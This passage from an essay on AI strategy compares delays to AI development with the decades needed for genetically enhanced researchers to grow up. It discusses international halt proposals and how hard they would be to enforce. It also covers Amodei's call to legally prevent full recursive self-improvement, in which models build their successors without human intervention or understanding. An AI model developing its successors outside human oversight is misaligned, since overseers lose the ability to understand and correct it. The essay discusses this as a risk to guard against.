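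That child would also have only the modest gains available today. A commenter, apparently Benson-Tilsen himself, guesses in a reply under his second essay that $200 million to $1 billion could make much stronger genetic methods technically possible within 5 to 10 years. The first children would then be born between about 2032 and 2037 and turn 20 between 2052 and 2057, a delay of 22 to 27 years. They would still need time to learn the subject and solve the problem.

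Some people want a delay with no fixed end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Vinge thought any such ban would fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large advantage that forbidding it only ensures somebody else gets it first.

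Benson-Tilsen's second essay suggests that a halt would be easier to start than to maintain. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its chips and energy use, but they can't easily find someone working on a new theory with an ordinary computer. Over several decades, such work could make powerful AI much cheaper to build. Enhanced people would probably be especially good at it, so the halt might become hardest to enforce just as the first of them grew up.

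Lifland agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a year or two is not enough. He thinks making the danger very small would take many years, and probably an international agreement. A delay of a year or two is also far too short to produce enhanced researchers, and they wouldn't be needed if Amodei is right that ordinary researchers can make great progress in that time.

Slower AI development could still help tool augmentation, which doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up. Amodei wants the law to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Such a rule would keep people in AI research longer than their usefulness alone would justify. Teams of people and AI would then have more time to surpass the best unaided researchers before AI does so alone.
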